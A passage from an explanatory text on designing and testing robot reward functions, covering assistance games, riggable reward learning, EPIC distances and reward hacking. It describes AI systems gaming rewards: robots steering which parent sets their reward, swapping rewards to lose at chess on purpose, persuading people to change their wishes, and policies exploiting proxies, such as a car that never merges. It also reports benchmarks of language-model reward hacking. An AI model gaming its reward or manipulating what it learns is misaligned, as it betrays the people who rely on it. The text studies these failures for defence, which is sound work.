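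The robot doesn't need a separate reward for asking questions, because an answer can help it earn more for the person. In one of their examples, a robot makes office supplies for a person who values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. It can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the robot can also ask which item the person prefers:

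- If it doesn't ask, 90 of one item is worth 45 on average, while 50 of each is always worth 50. It makes 50 of each.
- If it asks and the answer is paperclips, θ lies between 0.5 and 1 and averages 0.75. It makes 90 paperclips, worth 67.5 on average. If the answer is staples, 90 staples are worth the same.

Asking adds 17.5, so the robot asks first unless the interruption harms the person by more than that. A robot that was certain θ was 0.9 would make 90 paperclips without asking. If θ was really 0.1, they would be worth only 9.

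The person also has a reason to teach. In the original example, the person first makes two items while the robot watches. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so someone working alone would make two staples. But the robot might then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 and can lead the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50. In a simulated navigation task with 500 random sets of preferences, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that the robot learned the preferences better from demonstrations meant to teach than from ordinary expert demonstrations.

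This works only if the robot understands why the person acts as they do. The best pair of strategies depends on the person and the robot coordinating perfectly, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in reality. Finding those strategies also takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume that the person is perfectly rational. In the larger problems that could then be solved, the person still taught and the robot interpreted the person's actions as teaching.

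The designer still has to choose which preferences θ can describe. If the person cares most about the machine's noise, but θ covers only paperclips and staples, the robot will never ask about noise. Supporters can reply that listing many possible preferences is easier than guessing the right one. But a longer list takes more computation and may lead the robot to ask more questions.

A robot in an assistance game has a reason to recharge, because it can't fetch coffee with a flat battery, but it has no reason to put its battery ahead of the person. This answers an objection that people who want robots to have needs of their own might raise, which is that a robot without any will would let its battery run flat.

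### When the robot can influence what it learns

A robot that learns what to value while acting on what it has learned so far may steer its learning towards rewards that are easy to get. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a simulated robot on a small grid. The robot can ask its mother or father whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the first answer determines its reward function. As a banker it gets 10 for reaching a pile of money, and as a doctor it gets 1 for reaching a stethoscope. Each move subtracts 0.1 from its reward.

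They define two properties that protect against such steering. Learning is *unriggable* if the robot's choice of actions can't change which reward function it will end up with on average. It is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the robot's actions can reveal but not change. Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable, but the reverse isn't true. Which property holds in the example depends on what the parents would say:

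| Parents' answers | Learning is | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| They always agree, and both careers are equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | The chance of "banker" is 50 percent with either parent, but if they disagree, the result depends on whom the robot asks |
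| The mother always says "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The robot picks its reward by picking a parent |

In the riggable case, the robot can predict its mother's answer but still walks over to ask, because only her answer makes it certain to be a banker. It gets a total reward of 9.5, but would have got 9.9 by going straight to the money.

If both parents would say "doctor", the robot avoids asking. Without an answer, it gives each career a weight of one half, so it values the money at 5 and expects to earn 4.9 after one move, compared with less than 1 if it asks. But either parent would have told it to become a doctor, and by that standard going to the money earns −0.1.

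Riggable learning can even lead a robot to choose an option that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose moving has no penalty, and asking the mother takes an extra point off the reward for both bankers and doctors. The robot still asks her, because it gets 9 points as a banker and only 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable learning process can produce this kind of behaviour after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions.

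Unriggable learning isn't always safe either. In another example, a coin toss decides whether a robot plays white or black at chess, and the robot gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that losing earns the reward instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win stays at 50 percent, so the learning is unriggable. The robot swaps anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

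A robot that learns its values from people's reactions could steer its learning by choosing which people it spends time with. In an assistance game, learning is uninfluenceable in theory, because θ, which represents what the person wants, is fixed before the robot acts, and the robot can only find out what it is. In practice, a robot could also change what a person wants, for example by persuasion, and a game with a fixed θ does not model this.

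Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. A robot that has to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. It gains nothing by doing so if the reward is instead the one that person would have written had the robot never been switched on. For the robot on the grid, they defined the correct reward as the one its mother would name if it went straight to her. The robot then immediately collected the money when she would say "banker" and the stethoscope when she would say "doctor".

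The designer has to define such a rule in advance, including what counts as a mother and as asking her, so the grounding problem returns. The rule is also hard to combine with later corrections. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can change the learning process while the robot is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable. They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and modify.

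## Testing a reward function before relying on it

A designer can test a reward function in the same ways whether a person wrote it, a program found it or a robot learned it. The quickest tests need no training. The others use trained policies to catch mistakes that appear only after a robot has searched for the highest reward.

### Ranking a few attempts by hand

The simplest test is to describe two attempts, one clearly better than the other, and calculate which gets the higher total reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied this test to nine published reward functions for self-driving cars, comparing a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine functions gave the crash a higher total.

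The same test works for the humanoid crossing a ten-metre room. With the earlier two-term reward and an effort weight of 0.5, walking at 0.9 metres per second earns 0.46 per step and standing still −0.03. The crossing takes about 556 steps. Without discounting, the totals are:

- crossing the room: 256
- falling halfway: 128
- standing still: −17

So this reward ranks a walk that ends in a fall well above standing still. A penalty of more than about 145 for falling would reverse the order. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty would have to be about 750, because the fall comes more than five seconds into the walk.

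A designer can also calculate how much risk a reward makes worthwhile. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a successful drive is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Driving scores better on average than staying parked as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues converted such break-even points into kilometres per collision. Even the strictest of the nine rewards made driving worthwhile at crash rates up to 2,000 times their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

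With a realistic crash penalty, a car that cannot yet drive well might learn never to move, but Knox and colleagues point out that the designer can introduce the penalty gradually.

The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced, combines many such comparisons into one number between −1 and 1:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, and Q is the number that are in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

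Suppose the driving example also includes a risky car that arrives nine times in ten and otherwise crashes. Its average reward is 4, so the reward function ranks it above the parked car, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings match on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67. If the designer changes the crash to −100, the risky car's average falls to −1 and the coefficient rises to 1. But a coefficient of 1 guarantees agreement only on the options that someone compared, and this reward function still ranks driving above parking whenever fewer than one trip in eleven ends in a crash.

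Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions for the grid with food and water. The participants picked the better function 65 percent of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93 percent of the time when they also saw the coefficients. These coefficients came from a ranking of 12 attempts, but correlated strongly with coefficients from a ranking of 1,200. However, the ranking followed the task's measure of success, so it contained no human mistakes.

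In a second study, Muslimani, Du and colleagues had 11 practitioners tune eight reward weights for a simulated landing craft (*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 2026). Policies trained with the finished rewards landed on the target in 63 percent of attempts if the practitioner had seen the coefficient, and in 20 percent otherwise. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

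Ranking a robot's attempts can't reveal a reward function's mistakes about behaviour that none of the attempts include, as Tien and colleagues' failed robots showed. Measuring RoboReward's accuracy on recorded episodes has the same limit. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend ranking attempts that differ a lot, such as those from policies partly trained on different rewards. For a humanoid, these could include standing still, falling early and hopping backwards.

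### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A designer who has a trusted reward function can measure how far another one is from it without training a robot. Comparing their numbers directly would be misleading, because doubling a reward or adding potential-based shaping changes the numbers but not the best behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes a distance that ignores both changes, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC).

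The first step removes the shaping. Leaving out actions for simplicity, let m(s) be the average reward for a move that starts in state s, and m the average over all moves. The corrected reward for moving from s to s′ is

C(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm

A high potential at s′ raises the reward for moving there but lowers the average reward for moving on from it, m(s′), so the two effects cancel. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards, which doesn't depend on their scale. The distance is √((1 − ρ) / 2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

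Suppose a cup can be on a table, in a robot's hand or on the floor, and its owner's reward for each move is 2, 1 or 0, depending on where the cup ends up. A designer doubles these numbers and adds a potential of 10 for the table, with γ at 0.9. The new rewards are:

| From | To table | To hand | To floor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 3 | −8 | −10 | −5 |
| Hand | 13 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Floor | 13 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

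They look nothing like the owner's reward. The overall average is 5/3, so the corrected reward for moving the cup from the hand to the table is 13 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0.9 × 5/3 = 2. For leaving it on the table, it is 3 + 0.9 × (−5) + 5 − 0.9 × 5/3 = 2. The same calculation gives 0 for every move to the hand and −2 for every move to the floor. The owner's corrected reward is 1 for the table, 0 for the hand and −1 for the floor. The correlation between the two corrected rewards is 1, so the distance between them is 0.

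Suppose a robot has learned a reward of 2 for the table, 0 for the hand and 1 for the floor. After correction, these become 1, −1 and 0. If all nine moves count equally, the correlation with the owner's reward and the distance from it are both 0.5. Watching the robot wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it puts the cup on the table under both rewards. But if the table is full, the robot will drop the cup on the floor. Gleave and colleagues make this argument with three unnamed states.

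They also tested the distance on a simulated point that had to get around a wall. Policies trained on two learned rewards with distances below 0.1 from the true reward did nearly as well as an expert, while those trained on two others, with distances of about 0.6 and 0.8, did poorly.

The result depends on which moves the designer samples. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matched the true one except near a spot behind the wall, where it was higher than at the goal. The distance was only 0.02 when they sampled random movements, which rarely reached that spot, and 0.40 when they sampled a mixture of random and expert movements. A robot trained on Mirage did very badly. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the correction relies on a learned reward's values for moves outside its training data, where they are often inaccurate.

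A small distance limits how much reward the robot can lose, but only loosely. With γ at 0.99, the limit is at least 1,600 times the product of the distance and the typical size of the rewards. A large distance doesn't prove that a reward is bad, since the BIRD researchers found almost no relation between how close a reward was to the benchmark's own and how well robots learned from it.

Testing a reward function is hard mainly because designers of new tasks rarely have a true reward to compare it with. They can still compare rewards learned from different data or by different methods. If several agree, Gleave and colleagues consider them more likely to be correct, although methods that share a wrong assumption could make the same mistake.

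### Training a new policy on the finished reward

A robot that learned its policy and its reward together can behave well even if the reward is bad. To test the reward itself, the designer freezes it and trains a new policy from scratch. In the experiment with the wall, the two rewards that trained poor policies came from an adversarial method. The policies learned alongside them scored about −5, as good as a policy trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the frozen rewards scored −27 and −31. Finn and colleagues' pouring robot showed a similar drop.

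In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested learned rewards by using them to train new policies for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They learned each reward from the same number of comparisons, but varied how long the original policy trained while the reward was being learned. Longer training made the original policy better and the new ones worse, probably because a skilled policy produces mostly good clips, so the reward network is trained on few examples of the clumsy movements a new policy starts with. A designer who judged these rewards only by the original policy's performance would therefore choose the one that was worst for training new policies.

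If the new policy fails, the cause may be the learning algorithm rather than the reward. The designer can check by calculating the reward for a known good attempt. If the failed policy scores higher than the good attempt, the reward is wrong. If it scores lower, training didn't find the better behaviour, and another algorithm might. Hand-written rewards, like learned ones, need to be tested by training new policies. These tests need different random starting points and at least one other algorithm, because a designer who adjusts a reward by trial and error can fit it to the algorithm they used.

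### New surroundings and independent measures

The next test is to train and run the robot in surroundings not used in the design, such as a staircase with a railing or a box of a different size. Gleave and colleagues moved the wall in their task to block the old route. New policies trained on the two accurate rewards still did about as well as those trained on the true reward.

A robot with a wrong learned reward can still behave well in one new place by luck. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) added a second goal to a small grid. This distorted the values of a learned reward, but the robot still learned to behave well. They then describe adding an object that destroys the goal. The same reward would send the robot to that object, and it would earn none of the intended reward. Tests should therefore include changes that would make a robot behave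 differently under a wrong reward than under the intended one.

Designers should also measure things the reward leaves out. Knox and colleagues recommend checking a reward for missing outcomes, because the robot won't learn to seek or avoid anything the reward omits. For a humanoid, the measurements could include contact force, motor temperature, energy use and how close its hands come to people. A simple limit on contact force would have detected the problem with the arm that pressed too hard on a simulated patient. Measuring motor temperature requires long trials, because motors heat up slowly.

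If the designer adds the measured force to the reward and tunes the weight of that term until the robot stays within the force limit, the limit is no longer an independent test. The designer then needs to use a different measure or test the same limit in a different environment.

People can notice problems that nobody thought to measure. They should rate videos without seeing the reward, since a high score might make strange movements look clever. Clips with a high reward and a low rating, like those of the unnatural humanoids in the BIRD study, are the first to investigate. But ratings can't replace the force and temperature measurements.

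### Why no simplified reward is completely safe

All these tests can find mistakes, but none can prove that there are none left. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy reward would be safe no matter how a robot improved its score. Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under the true reward and J₂ its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

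J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A robot that changes from π′ to π then gains proxy reward and loses true reward.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, so it is hackable. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a set of rooms above one that is better for the owner, so leaving out the kitchen seems safe.

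The proxy reward stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time is worth 0.5 under both the proxy and the owner's reward. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 0 under the proxy and 1 to the owner. The first policy therefore scores higher under the proxy, although the owner prefers the second.

Skalse and colleagues considered all stochastic policies, which choose actions with certain probabilities. They proved that a proxy reward that can never be hacked must rank these policies exactly as the true reward does. The only exceptions are trivial cases where one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

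A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. A robot can shift these frequencies in any direction its surroundings allow by slightly changing its action probabilities. Unless the returns under two reward functions rise and fall together in every such direction, some small shift raises one and lowers the other. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this, because they also leave room for small shifts.

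This rules out the popular hope that a designer could write a simple reward for one narrow task and be certain that more training would never conflict with the owner's other wishes. It doesn't mean that every robot will hack its reward, because the definition counts even tiny losses and policies that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that it clearly is. The proof also assumes a finite number of states and actions. A humanoid's movements are continuous, but that seems unlikely to make a proxy safer.

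Skalse and colleagues proved that if the policies are limited to a finite list, there is always a useful proxy that differs from the true reward but can't be hacked. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a minor condition that the proof had left out. The designer's own reward may not be one of these proxies, but the designer can test every policy on a finite list. For example, they could train 20 policies and let the reward choose only among those that pass. The robot must then stop learning, because further training would produce policies that aren't on the list.

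Another option is to stop training early. In the simulations in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a cautious stopping rule always prevented the true reward from falling as the proxy rose. But it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

When a robot is trained in simulation, an inaccurate simulator can also make the worse of two policies look better, even if the reward is perfect. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the guarantee for finite lists doesn't hold in this case. The final tests therefore have to include the physical robot.

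### Stronger learners and the same reward

A reward that passes every test with one learner can fail with a more capable learner. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin and playing a video game. They then trained policy networks of very different sizes on these rewards. With five of the nine, larger networks got more of the faulty reward but less of the true reward. In four of these cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size.

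In one traffic task, the policy controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway. The true goal was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Suppose ten cars drive at 25 metres per second and slow to 20 if an eleventh merges at that speed. The average speed is 20 with the merge, but about 22.7 if the eleventh car stays parked on the ramp and never finishes its journey. Smaller networks learned to merge and larger ones learned to stop the car, so tests with only a small network would have suggested that the proxy was fine.

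Pan and colleagues also strengthened the learner through longer training, more precise actions and better observations, testing each on one task. All three changes tended to lower the true reward. The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases, so a good correlation early in training does not protect against this decline. With the other four rewards, larger networks did no harm, and in the video game they raised both the proxy and the true reward.

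Newer evidence comes mostly from language models, and it is mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests and found a gap that was smaller for stronger models but never zero. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models and found substantially more hacking in the one trained with reinforcement learning. These results are compatible, because a more capable language model may infer the user's intent better, while reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scores well. A walking policy has no information about its designer's intentions, so the results of Pan and colleagues are probably a better guide to robots, even though none of their tasks involved a body with many joints.

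Small changes to training can also affect how soon a model begins to hack its reward. In *SimHack* (2026), the timing varied widely for the same starting model depending on the learning rate, the order of the tasks and the number of attempts per step. A starting model that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach the point where it hacked in most of its attempts.

Automatic detectors of bad policies cannot yet replace testing. Pan and colleagues tried to detect such policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector they report in detail did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

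If a test reveals a loophole, the designer may not have to start again. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that keeps the written reward and learns a correction from comparisons between the robot's attempts and those of a safer policy. Where the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the method mainly lowers the reward for the worse attempt. On tasks from Pan and colleagues' study, it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a whole reward, although a program rather than a person judged the attempts.

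A designer should repeat the tests after every repair and whenever the learner improves, whether through a larger network, longer training, a new algorithm, finer control or better sensors. The hand ranking needs new clips of the improved robot, because the old clips can't show behaviour the old robot never discovered. It also helps to save policies throughout training and test each one on a measure that isn't in the reward. If the reward keeps rising while that measure gets worse, the designer can return to the last good policy and look for the loophole.
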